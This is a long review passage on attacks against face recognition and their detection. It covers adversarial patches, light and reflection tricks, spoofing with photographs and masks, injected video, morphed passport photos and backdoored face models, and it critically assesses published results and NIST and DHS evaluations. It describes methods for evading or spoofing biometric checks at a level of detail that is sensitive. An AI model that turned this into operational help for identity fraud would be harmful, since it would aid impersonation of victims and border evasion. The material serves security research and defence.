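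Mahmood Sharif and colleagues began this line of work with *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which they printed patterns on spectacle frames. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the study foundational but, citing AdvHat (2019), add that the glasses did not work against newer face models. In AdvHat, Komkov and Petiushko put a printed sticker on a hat to attack ArcFace, a face network that researchers still use as a standard target. Wang and colleagues report that this attack only stopped the wearer from being recognised and did not make them pass for someone else.

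Petiushko also took part in one of the better-documented recent experiments. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey patch for the forehead using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned. Their program added blurred spots one at a time, each time keeping the spot that lowered the wearer's similarity to his own photograph the most. This took roughly 10,000 queries. Before printing anything, they pasted the patch into digital photographs and compared it with two simpler ways of covering the forehead:

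| What covered the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The figures are the share of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) that no longer matched the same person. On ArcFace, nearly all of the effect comes from the optimisation. On FaceNet, a stranger's forehead alone causes most of the effect, so the patch's success there is weaker evidence that the pattern itself transfers between models.

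Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no results for people wearing a plain rectangle for comparison. These rates are also per frame, and a guard needs only one correct match to identify someone. ArcFace still recognised the wearers in about a third of frames, so a camera that watched them for a minute would probably have identified them.

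An attack that only prevents a match can help someone hide from surveillance, but it is of little use for breaking into a bank account, where a failed match means rejection. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which five volunteers each held a phone near the lower part of their face while its screen showed a pattern made for them. In successful attempts, a real camera system still detected a face but no longer verified the volunteer's identity. The phone also hides part of the face, so the pattern's effect is best judged by comparison with a phone whose screen is blank.

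Impersonation has succeeded much less often against commercial products. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) made impersonation patches using only FaceNet and tested them on three commercial services. The patches succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. The paper suggests that people could print such patches and wear them to unlock phones, but these success rates give little reason to expect that to work. They are far below the digital rates that AdvFaceGAN reached on Face++ and Aliyun, where the attacker could change the whole photograph and had trained against several models.

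In most of the experiments that Wang and colleagues review, researchers photograph a person wearing the pattern in a laboratory and submit the pictures to an open model or a commercial comparison service. This skips whatever liveness check a phone or door terminal would run. Only four of the papers cited in the survey tested complete systems, such as the unlocking feature of an iPhone 11 or the payment app Alipay.

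### Make-up

Make-up attracts less attention than a patterned sticker. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which software identified the parts of a face that mattered most to a recognition model, and a make-up artist then painted those areas in natural-looking colours to evade recognition. Others have tried to impersonate someone else with make-up, for instance with computed eye shadow.

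Make-up attacks are difficult because a person has to reproduce the design by hand. Wang and colleagues note that results vary for this reason, and that one group switched to eye-shadow patches applied like temporary tattoos. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) also says that make-up attacks have proved hard to carry over to real-world conditions.

### Infrared light, projectors and reflections

An attacker can change how a face appears to a camera without putting anything on the skin, by hiding small infrared lamps under the brim of a hat. People cannot see the light, but it can show up as bright spots in the camera image. This works better for evasion than for impersonation, because a few spots can disrupt a face but cannot easily imitate the continuous shape of someone else's. Many cameras now filter out infrared light, which blocks the attack.

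A camera that recognises faces by near-infrared light cannot use such a filter. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes attacks on four near-infrared research models using patches meant to escape human notice. Volunteers took part in the physical tests. An impersonation counted as successful if the target became the model's most likely answer. Verification is stricter because the most likely answer can still score below the threshold for a match.

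An attacker can use a projector to cast a whole pattern onto the face. After calibrating the camera and projector once, the attacker can target one enrolled user after another, which *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) identifies as a practical advantage over printed objects. Calibration is the hard part, and it requires converting between the colours sent to the projector and the colours the camera records, a step that *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes. A projector also cannot darken anything, so the attacker has to work with the skin and room light already there.

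In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the camera and the attacker, and a screen to one side shows the victim's face. The camera sees the attacker through the glass with a faint reflection of the victim on top:

picture = (1 − R) × attacker + R × victim

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their estimate. The attacker needs no access to the model and does not have to compute a pattern. The abstract promises "high impersonation success rates", and the highest figure is 32.75%. But it counts every frame in which the system accepted the attacker as somebody else, including people whose faces were not in the picture at all. The rates for the chosen victim are much lower:

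| Model | Accepted as anyone else, FMR 5% | Accepted as the victim, FMR 5% | Accepted as anyone else, FMR 1% | Accepted as the victim, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0% |

All five are open models. At a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, a system accepts about one ordinary stranger in 20, so the rates at which these models accepted the attacker as the victim are of the same order as those for an impostor who alters nothing. The buffalo_l result at an FMR of 1% is harder to dismiss, because that model accepted at least one frame as the victim in 27 of 100 videos, and one is enough for a match in a system that checks frames continuously. Even so, an FMR of 1% is far more lenient than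 the setting in NIST's visa test.

The "attacker" in the experiment was a photograph on a laptop screen, not a living person. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that human subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but this is hard to accept for the liveness checks. A liveness detector should reject a face on a screen, yet the three they used accepted 90% to 95% of the plain laptop pictures as live before any reflection appeared. With a strong reflection, the detectors accepted 80% to 96%, and two of the three accepted fewer pictures than before. The experiment therefore can't show that the reflection defeats a working liveness check.

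### A photograph under a coloured lamp

AdvColor, the attack that Cao and colleagues built around their colour search, is simpler still. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim and lights it with a coloured lamp. The researchers report that it got past a complete recognition pipeline, made up of a liveness check, an image quality check and a face matcher, with a success rate of 88%.

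AdvColor does not alter a living face, and it does not fool the matcher, which correctly recognises the person in the photograph. The attacker can therefore choose any victim whose picture he has, and the lamp's only job is to defeat the liveness check. How well it does that depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Test | Passed the liveness check | Passed all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, ordinary light | 7% | not reported |
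| Research model, best shooting position | 96% | 88% |
| Research model, best reusable colour, camera facing the photograph | 95% | 87% |
| Research model, same colour, camera turned by 30 degrees | 60% | 42% |
| Commercial product of "Company A", random colours | 10.6% | liveness check only |
| Commercial product of "Company B", random colours | 3.2% | liveness check only |

The 88% therefore comes from the most favourable position, against open research models. It may also be slightly too high, because the paper's definition of "overall" success, read literally, counts only photographs that had already passed the first two stages. If so, the true rate would be at most 84% (88% of 96%).

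The commercial results come from 500 photographs. Cao and colleagues could not feasibly search for the best colour on these products, so a determined attacker might do better. However, they do not report how often the same prints passed in ordinary light, so the lamp's contribution is unknown. One obstacle was that a product may require the picture to include the area around the face, which exposes the edges of the paper.

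A colour that fools one liveness model may have little effect on another. When the researchers tested their best reusable colour on a model trained on CelebA-Spoof, a dataset of about 10,000 people, it fooled the model 31.6% of the time. Searching for a new colour for each picture raised this to 98% for printed and on-screen photographs.

### Whether visible attacks are the greater threat

With AdvColor, Cao and colleagues challenged the usual practice among researchers of trying to make adversarial changes invisible, since nobody is there to notice the changes at an unattended door terminal. They surveyed people in industry through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the respondents, 78% considered attacks with no limit on visible changes more harmful than barely visible ones, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All respondents named cheap equipment as a main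 factor in how threatening an attack is.

The survey is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. The text reports 40 respondents, but the table in the appendix adds up to 50, which is probably right, since 78% of 40 would be 31.2 people. Respondents described their own expertise, and they rated AdvColor after reading its inventors' account of it and of how well the other attacks performed. Half said that customers had already reported problems, but the survey did not record actual break-ins, and the paper describes the problems once as "perceptible attacks" and elsewhere as adversarial attacks in general.

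The argument holds up better on the commercial results. An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if it is easy to repeat, and anyone can buy the lamp used in this one. If each try had an independent 3.2% chance of passing Company B's liveness check, an attacker would have a 15% chance of passing at least once in five tries. At Company A's 10.6%, the chance would be 43%. Real tries with the same photograph are probably not independent, and the matcher still has to accept the picture, but even a tenth of these rates would alarm a bank.

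AdvColor is easy, though, because it needs no access to the system's data, not because it is visible. The respondents gave a similar reason for worrying less about invisible changes, which was that large companies protect the connection between camera and software fairly well. That holds for a wall-mounted terminal, but much less for a selfie check on the attacker's own phone, where an injection attack could deliver changes too small to see. Invisibility also matters wherever a person looks at the picture, as the administrator does in the attendance system that Huang et al. imagined.

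Software can also detect a visible attack. Company B's product was so sensitive to lighting that it often rejected pictures taken under coloured light before its liveness model assessed them.

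## Photographs, masks and injected video, and how they are detected

The simplest way to match someone's stored reference is to show the system that person's face. An attacker can hold up a photograph of the victim, play a video of her on a tablet, wear a mask made in her likeness, or feed the software a recording in place of the camera's image. In each case, the face matcher correctly reports a match, because it is comparing two likenesses of the same person.

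A more accurate matcher doesn't help. If the copy is as good as an ordinary photograph, the matcher rejects it only about as often as it rejects the victim herself. The best false non-match rate (FNMR) in NIST's visa test was 0.14%, so a copy of that quality would match more than 99.8% of the time. The system therefore needs a second model to judge whether the picture came from a living person in front of a real camera. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, then roughly

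chance that one attempt succeeds = (1 − FNMR) × share of copies that the second model accepts

The first factor is almost 1, so nearly all the protection comes from the second. Masks are a partial exception, because a mask must look enough like the victim for the matcher to accept it.

### How software tells a face from a copy

Engineers call this second step presentation attack detection, and vendors usually sell it as "liveness detection". A passive detector uses only the picture or video it receives and requires no action from the user. It finds the face, usually keeps some of the image around it, and checks for traces of copying.

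A photograph of a photograph has been through two cameras and a printer or screen, and each leaves marks. Printers build colours out of tiny dots, and paper reflects light more evenly than skin does. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera sensor's grid. Suppose a picture of a tablet covers 1,000 columns of screen pixels but only 960 columns of the sensor. The two grids then move out of alignment and back 40 times across the picture, which can produce 40 faint bands. Software can find these bands by splitting the picture into patterns that repeat at different widths, called spatial frequencies, and checking whether one is unusually strong.

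Most current detectors are neural networks that learn such cues from labelled examples of real faces and attacks. The network returns a score, and the system rejects the picture if the score passes a threshold. A network trained to detect the traces of paper and screens may be poor at detecting silicone masks.

Extra sensors record information that an ordinary colour picture lacks. A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of the face, for instance by timing how long light takes to return. The tip of a real nose is several centimetres closer to the sensor than the ears, while a photograph is flat. Many screens give off almost no infrared light, so a face shown on a tablet largely disappears when viewed with a near-infrared camera. A mask has the right depth, but its material may reflect infrared light differently from skin.

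An active detector prompts the user to do something an attacker could not have prepared, such as turning the head to a randomly chosen side. A printed photograph can't do this, and a recorded video will probably show the wrong movement. But an attacker can follow the prompt while wearing a silicone mask or using a live face swap, software that replaces the attacker's face with the victim's in every frame while keeping the attacker's movements.

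### The two errors

The standard measures are clumsy names for simple quantities. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. If a higher score means that an attack is more likely, then for a threshold T

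APCER(T) = share of attack samples that score below T

BPCER(T) = share of genuine samples that score T or more

Raising the threshold lowers the BPCER and raises the APCER. An airport that sends thousands of honest travellers through automated gates will want a low BPCER, while a bank may accept more false alarms to keep attackers out of accounts.

The right balance also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account, 100 of them with a false face, and the detector has an APCER of 7% and a BPCER of 1%. It stops 93 attackers and lets 7 through. It also flags 999 honest applicants, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flags is an attacker. The bank needs a way to handle the honest applicants it flags, but if it offers a quick second try, attackers get one too.

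### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested passive detectors on a large scale in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. The results for particular products are out of date, but they show in unusual detail how a detector can be excellent against one attack and useless against another.

In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 prototype algorithms to NIST, which ran them on stored images of about 21,000 genuine faces and 20,000 attacks of nine types. NIST tested all 82 on detecting impersonation, using five of the attack types, and 27 of them also on detecting evasion, using all nine. It named only the three types that several developers handled well: photographs on paper or a tablet, flexible silicone masks covering the whole head, and ordinary protective masks, which matter only for evasion. It kept the other six secret to discourage developers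 from tuning their software to the test.

The table gives the share of impersonation attacks that went undetected (APCER) when the threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine faces. The medians are calculated from NIST's results for all 82 algorithms.

| Attack | Best algorithm | Median algorithm | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, edges or hands visible | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Photograph, zoomed in | 0.5% | 41% | 0% |
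| Silicone mask | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 89% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 92% | 10% |

The best algorithms did far better than the median. Fourteen algorithms missed about 1% or less of the ordinary photographs, while 15 missed all of them. The liveness checks that accepted plain laptop pictures in the Ghost Attack experiment also performed badly.

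Some of the worst scores are partly due to the scoring rules. NIST counted any image that an algorithm failed to process as a detected attack. Five of the 15 algorithms could not process more than 1% of the genuine faces, so no threshold could bring their BPCER down to 1%, and NIST recorded an APCER of 100% for them. One of the five, from iProov, had the best result on type 1 when NIST instead fixed the APCER at 1%. Another algorithm, from FacePhi, missed every photograph at a BPCER of 1% but at most 1% of them at a BPCER of 1.1%. It presumably gave many images the same score, so a tiny change of threshold changed the result for all of them.

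The zoomed photographs were the same pictures with the paper's edges and the attacker's hands out of view. CyberLink's second algorithm missed 1.6% of the originals and 60% of the zoomed versions, and one from Alice Biometrics missed none of the originals and 22% of the zoomed versions. Apparently these detectors had relied heavily on what surrounded the face. Ngan and colleagues' detailed results contradict their statement that error rates rose "across all algorithms". One Veridas algorithm's miss rate fell from 62% to 43%, and several others' rates also fell, which is why the median hardly changed.

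A zero in the table is also less certain than it looks. NIST had only 207 still images of silicone masks. Missing none of 207 independent attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, and the rate could be higher if the images show the same few masks. NIST prints an uncertainty of "± 0" next to such results because it estimated uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, and resampling a set with no misses can't produce a miss.

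An operator faces a harder problem than any single row of the table suggests, because he has to choose one threshold before he knows which attack is coming. NIST also reported what share of genuine users each algorithm would reject if its threshold were set to miss only 1% of a given attack. A single threshold that met this target for every attack would reject the highest of these shares. For the best of the 82 algorithms, again iProov's, that was about 38% of genuine users, compared with 2% for ordinary photographs alone. When NIST announced the results, Ngan said that some developers' algorithms caught two or three types of attack but none caught them all.

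Combining algorithms greatly reduced errors. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four strong ones, from CyberLink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON. Scores run from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack), so if one detector wrongly gives a mask −0.2, another's +0.9 outweighs the mistake. This works when the detectors make different mistakes, as these evidently did. The combination cut the misses on type 1 from 7% to 0.4%, and the share of genuine users rejected under the single-threshold calculation from 38% to 16%.

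That gain is probably somewhat overstated, because NIST picked the four for their results on the same images. For evasion, a different group of four beat every individual algorithm on most attacks but missed 15% of zoomed photographs, while the best individual algorithm missed 6%. The four impersonation detectors would take about 11 seconds per picture if run one after another on NIST's server, though an operator could run them in parallel.

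Video helped some algorithms and hurt others. NIST had both a video and a still picture for 79 impersonation attacks and 538 genuine sessions. When set to miss 1% of attacks (an APCER of 1%), one algorithm from Kasikorn Labs rejected 19% of genuine users on stills and 2% on video. When set to reject 1% of genuine users (a BPCER of 1%), Kakao Brain's better algorithm missed 1% of attacks on stills and 4% on video, a difference of only two or three attacks.

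All of this concerns software that receives a finished picture from an ordinary camera, such as a photograph a passport applicant sends in. NIST did not test depth sensors, infrared light or active challenges.

### Tests since then

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested active systems as well, in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Both passive and active detection can be effective, but the BPCER needs improvement, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. DHS did not name the participants, but some companies identified themselves. Idemia Public Security says its system caught every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group. A passive system from ID R&D also caught every attack and met the usability threshold on several devices, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD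 scores in DHS evaluation*. Vendors whose systems did badly have no reason to identify themselves, so these two results don't show how the typical product performed.

More recent results come from another DHS programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these figures for the systems that did best:

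| System | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | about 6% | met the organisers' goal |

Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the organisers' limit for accepted attacks, compared with three of the six active ones. Only two other passive systems came close. Paravision's chief product officer took the results as proof that passive detection is no longer the weaker option, but they prove it only for Paravision's own product. Paravision (2026) also says that its product beat the best active system on security. It beat Idemia's, but not the unnamed active system that stopped every attack.

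The effort behind an attack is a poor guide to whether a detector will miss it. The DHS tests sort attacks into classes A, B and C, with C the most elaborate. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware's passive system stopped every class C attack. But it exceeded the overall limit for accepted attacks, so it must have accepted some of the simpler ones.

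LivDet-Face is a competition that tests whether detectors can handle attacks their developers have never seen. The organisers withhold the test images and fix the decision threshold in advance. These conditions are closer to an operator's than NIST's method, which sets each threshold after the scores are in. The winner of the 2024 image category had an average classification error of 4.93%, according to Biometric Update's *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*. The company Mitek says it took the first three places in 2026, but a buyer can't tell how many attacks got through from a ranking without error rates.

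Even good liveness checks make far more errors than face matchers do. Idemia's active check rejected nearly one in 20 genuine users, about 34 times the best false non-match rate in NIST's visa test, though the two tests used different people and conditions. Users have to pass both models, and the liveness check is more likely to reject a genuine user.

### Video that never passed through the lens

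Every detector described so far assumes that a real camera took the picture. In an injection attack, no real camera took it, or at least not during the current session. Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics told an industry conference in October 2026 that attackers can insert false data at three points (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). They can replace the camera feed, so that the app receives a prepared video from what appears to be a camera. They can tamper with the app or the device to swap the picture after capture. Or they can change the data as it travels from the app to the server that makes the decision.

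Allgrove counts six injection methods. Four use a fake or modified capture device, such as a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a camera. The other two replace data that a real camera has captured. Some methods work much better than others. Allgrove says emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, "mostly don't work" against systems built to detect injection.

Image analysis is poor at detecting injected video for two reasons. First, the traces that reveal a printed or displayed face arise when a camera photographs paper or a screen, and an injected video skips that step. A deepfake, a synthetic video that shows a person doing things they never did, may leave other traces that software can look for. Second, the attacker may not need a deepfake, because he can inject a recording of the victim's own successful selfie check if he has obtained one. That recording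 shows a living person in front of a real camera. A detector that examines only the pixels accepted it the first time and will give it the same score again. Detecting the replay requires information about when and where the video came from, which the pixels don't contain.

Defenders therefore check how the image reached the server as well as the image itself. In device attestation, a protected chip in the phone signs a statement about the state of the device and the app, for example that nobody has modified the operating system. The server verifies the signature and can reject a phone that fails. This makes it harder to replace the camera feed or tamper with the app, and if the app also signs what it captures, the server can detect changes made on the network path. Attestation provides no evidence about what is in front of the lens, so an unmodified phone pointed at a tablet will pass. It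 is also of little use when people verify themselves in a web browser on an ordinary computer, where they can use any webcam.

Software can also examine the session itself, such as how the supposed camera responds to a change of settings or how regularly its frames arrive. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a detector of this kind that uses no visual cues, and presents it as a second layer alongside liveness detection. It makes sense to use both, since a photograph held up to a real webcam produces a normal session.

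A third defence checks that the images are being captured live. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who spoke alongside Allgrove, described a check in which the user's screen flashes shapes in random order. The camera records their reflections in the user's eyes, and the system compares the order of the reflections with the order shown. With four shapes and five flashes, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible orders, so an old recording would have about a 0.1% chance of containing the right one.

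An attacker using a live face swap can see the shapes as they appear, so he doesn't have to guess them. But his software would have to draw each one into both eyes, in the right place and without a noticeable delay. Schuckers says that this "really raises the bar", and it plainly does for today's face-swapping apps, but the account of her talk contains no error rates. How difficult the check remains to defeat also depends on the next generation of face-swapping software. Glasses or bright daylight could presumably hide the reflections in genuine users' eyes, too.

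These defences leave gaps between companies as well as between techniques. Allgrove said that vendors disagree on how much of the data's path they are responsible for, and that some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it. A bank that buys a liveness check from one of those vendors could have nobody monitoring the data after that point. Products are also hard to compare, because testing for injection is less settled than testing for photographs and masks. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a laboratory test in which morphed images, deepfakes and animated avatars all failed to get into one company's phone software, but the laboratory limited that conclusion to the attacks it had tried.

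### A convincing deepfake may not match anyone

Research on deepfakes and liveness checks goes back at least to *Seeing is Living?* (2022), which re-examined the security of facial liveness verification in light of deepfakes. Much of the work on detection depends on collections of deepfake videos. However, Schuckers reported that when her laboratory examined the benchmark datasets developers use to train detectors, the fakes in most of them did not match the person they were supposed to show.

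A face swap can fool a viewer without fooling a matcher. People watching a video of a politician mainly notice whether the face looks real and moves naturally, and they fill in the likeness from the hair, the voice and the setting. A matcher compares the swapped face's embedding with the target's, and the embedding of a blend of two people's features may be too far from either person's to match. Schuckers' laboratory therefore began testing face-swapping apps. One produced a video in which every frame matched the target. Another looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the user's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched.

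A detector's score on such a dataset doesn't show how many of the fakes could open a victim's account, because a fake must match the victim as well as pass the liveness check. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 deepfakes, of which 200 match their targets, and a detector catches 900. Its APCER is 10%, but the 100 fakes it missed could include anywhere from none to 100 of the matching ones, so the share of matching fakes that get through could be anything from zero to half.

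There is some reason to fear the worse end of that range. A poor swap that fails to match may have visible flaws that make it easy to detect, and a detector trained on many such swaps may learn to look for those flaws. But a good match requires the software to change more of the attacker's face, which could leave more traces. Schuckers' finding was reported without a list of datasets or a count, so we can't tell from it which effect is larger. Testers could find out by running every fake through a face matcher and measuring the APCER only on those that match.

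## Morphed reference photographs and tampered face models

An attacker can alter the stored photograph, or the network that compares it with his live face, and leave his face unchanged. A liveness check won't detect either attack, because a real person is standing in front of a real camera.

Morphing blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) was the first academic work to describe the attack, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025). A man who is free to travel could apply for a passport with a morph of himself and a man who is not. If the passport office accepts the picture, it issues a genuine document that both men can use.

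Slovenia's interior ministry described travellers who paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros for morphed passports and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. In 2020, several passengers on one flight got through automated gates with such passports before a Polish border guard caught one of them. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother note that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases, and an office without a detector can't count the morphs it missed.

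### Why one picture can match two people

The face embeddings of two strangers are about 90 degrees apart. If a morph of the two has an embedding halfway between theirs, it is about 45 degrees from each. That is a cosine similarity of 0.71, well above the typical threshold of 0.37 that Terhörst and colleagues give for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000.

At the border, the system compares the morph with a new photograph, which never matches the old one perfectly. Let c be the similarity between a contributor's new photograph and the one that went into the morph, and q the similarity between the two contributors. The morph then scores roughly

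c × √((1 + q) / 2)

For two strangers (q = 0) and a new photograph with c = 0.7, the score is 0.49, and the morph passes. If the contributors look somewhat alike (q = 0.2), the score rises to 0.54. These scores are approximate because morphing software blends the pictures, and the embedding of a blended picture may not be an exact blend of the contributors' embeddings.

The formula also suggests why a more tolerant matcher is more vulnerable to morphs. Good matchers tolerate ageing, poor lighting and a new beard, so they give a high c to two photographs of the same person. If c rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the morph's score rises from 0.49 to 0.64. A better matcher can also reach the same FMR with a lower threshold, which makes the morph even more likely to be accepted. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would stop the first morph in the example but also reject every genuine traveller who scores between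 0.37 and 0.5.

NIST's results fit this account. NIST measures how often a morph matches both contributors at an FMR of one in 10,000, and in 2022 it reported that more accurate algorithms tended to be more vulnerable. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results for five leading developers that Mei Ngan of NIST showed in May 2026. Their algorithms' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little or not at all. Ngan hopes that the morphing problem "may naturally go away" if developers learn to separate twins. This is plausible because a model that separates twins must give a low score to faces that differ only slightly, but current models are far from doing so.

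At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, presented early results that were more encouraging for the matchers. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that she measured their resistance with the Morphing Attack Potential, a metric in the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025. It is a table showing how many morphs match in at least a given number of attempts on at least a given number of systems. A morph that fools several systems repeatedly is more dangerous than one that fools a single system once, especially when the attacker doesn't know which system a border uses. Franco also found that the attacks were improving. For now, NIST's seven-year comparison is the stronger evidence.

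People do not reliably detect morphed photographs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde reported that untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them beforehand improved this by only 10 per cent, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living did no better. Robertson recommends choosing border staff with an unusual natural talent for comparing unfamiliar faces.

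### Detection with one photograph and with two

A passport office that receives a new application may have only the suspect picture to examine. Software for this case, called single-image morph attack detection, looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or ghostly outlines around the irises and nostrils. Retouching the picture, or printing and rescanning it, can remove many of these traces.

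Differential morph attack detection compares the passport picture with a trusted photograph that the border gate has just taken. It usually uses face recognition technology to check whether the passport picture contains features of somebody other than the traveller. This method depends less on how the forger made the morph than methods that examine only the passport picture.

NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-photograph detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine pictures, if they had trained on output from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the share caught could drop to well below 40%. The best two-photograph detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, but their results were more consistent across morphing methods. The results had not changed much in Ngan's May 2026 update. One of the leading two-photograph detectors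 caught about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and single-photograph detectors still struggled with new methods.

New morphing methods keep appearing, and NIST recently added morphs from two that use diffusion, the family of techniques behind many AI image generators. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology considers such morphs the hardest to detect and recommends including them in training data. Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana instead trained a detector on artificial traces of blending, without producing any morphs, and reports that it worked better on high-quality morphs.

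Another approach is to undo the blend. If a morph is roughly the average of two faces and the gate camera captures one of them, software can in principle subtract that face and reconstruct the other. The result should be the accomplice's face if the passport picture is a morph, and the traveller's own face if it is genuine. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the public results page for these tests, announces a new track for such "demorphing".

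The page also uses the terms of the new ISO standard. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs that a detector misses, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photographs that it wrongly flags. NIST's summary table fixes the BSCER at 0.3%, which is stricter than the 1% used for the figures above, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

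As with liveness checks, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If a passport office receives a million applications a year and 100 contain morphs, a detector that catches 40 of the morphs at a BSCER of 1% also flags about 10,000 honest applicants, or 250 for each morph caught. Even at a BSCER of 0.3%, staff would have about 3,000 false alarms to investigate.

### Using a detector in practice

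Ngan and Grother's guidance of August 2025 starts with the number of cases that staff can review. A passport office that expects few morphs might set a high threshold, which keeps false alarms within its daily review capacity but misses more morphs. An agency that enrols people remotely might set a low threshold and send everyone it flags to an office for a supervised photograph, as long as most applicants can get there.

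Automated gates are harder to configure because the morph detector's false alarms add to the matcher's. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency could compensate by lowering the match threshold slightly. That would keep the queue moving but let more morphs past the matcher, so it only makes sense if the detector catches more morphs than the change lets in. Ngan and Grother also suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs in person.

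If a detector flags a traveller, staff can take a new, high-quality photograph and compare it with the passport picture. In the formula above, a morph of two strangers gets only about 71% of the usual score, however good the new photograph is. A genuine picture that scored badly because of the gate camera should now score normally. A score that stays much lower than usual is evidence of a morph if the passport was issued recently, but ageing could explain it if the passport is old. Staff can also look for moles or scars that are missing from one picture, and check fingerprints if the passport stores them.

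A passport office that has only a suspect picture can compare it with the applicant's earlier photographs or search its whole database. For a genuine renewal, the search should return the applicant's old pictures with very high match scores. Searching with a morph may return pictures of two different people, all with somewhat lower scores.

Ngan argued in 2026 that the best detectors are close to being useful, and suggested running them "behind the scenes" first, with staff investigating flagged cases afterwards. This would also give agencies their first estimate of how common morphs are. Both she and the guidance consider it better to stop applicants from submitting their own pictures, for instance by photographing them in person, than to rely on detection.

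### A model that fails only for chosen people

An attacker who can change the face network doesn't need to tamper with any photograph. He can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs he chooses. Many developers adapt free public models, so a dishonest supplier could alter one and offer it as an improved version.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed that such a backdoor can depend only on who is in the picture, with no need for special glasses, make-up or any other signal. One version makes two chosen people match each other. Another stops two photographs of a chosen person from matching.

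Two people's embeddings differ mainly along one direction in a space of 512 dimensions. A model that ignores that direction can no longer tell these two people apart, but it can still use the other 511 dimensions to separate everyone else. Ignoring one direction removes on average only 1/512, or about 0.2%, of a random embedding's squared length. To hide one person, the model ignores the direction that all photographs of him share. This leaves only the differences between his photographs, such as pose and lighting, which point in all directions, so each picture seems to show a different person.

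Zehavi and colleagues tested both versions on FaceNet with photographs from LFW and from SLLFW, a harder variant in which the pairs of different people look alike:

| Backdoor | Test collection | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides one person | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% |
| Hides one person | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% |
| Merges two people | LFW | 99.35% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
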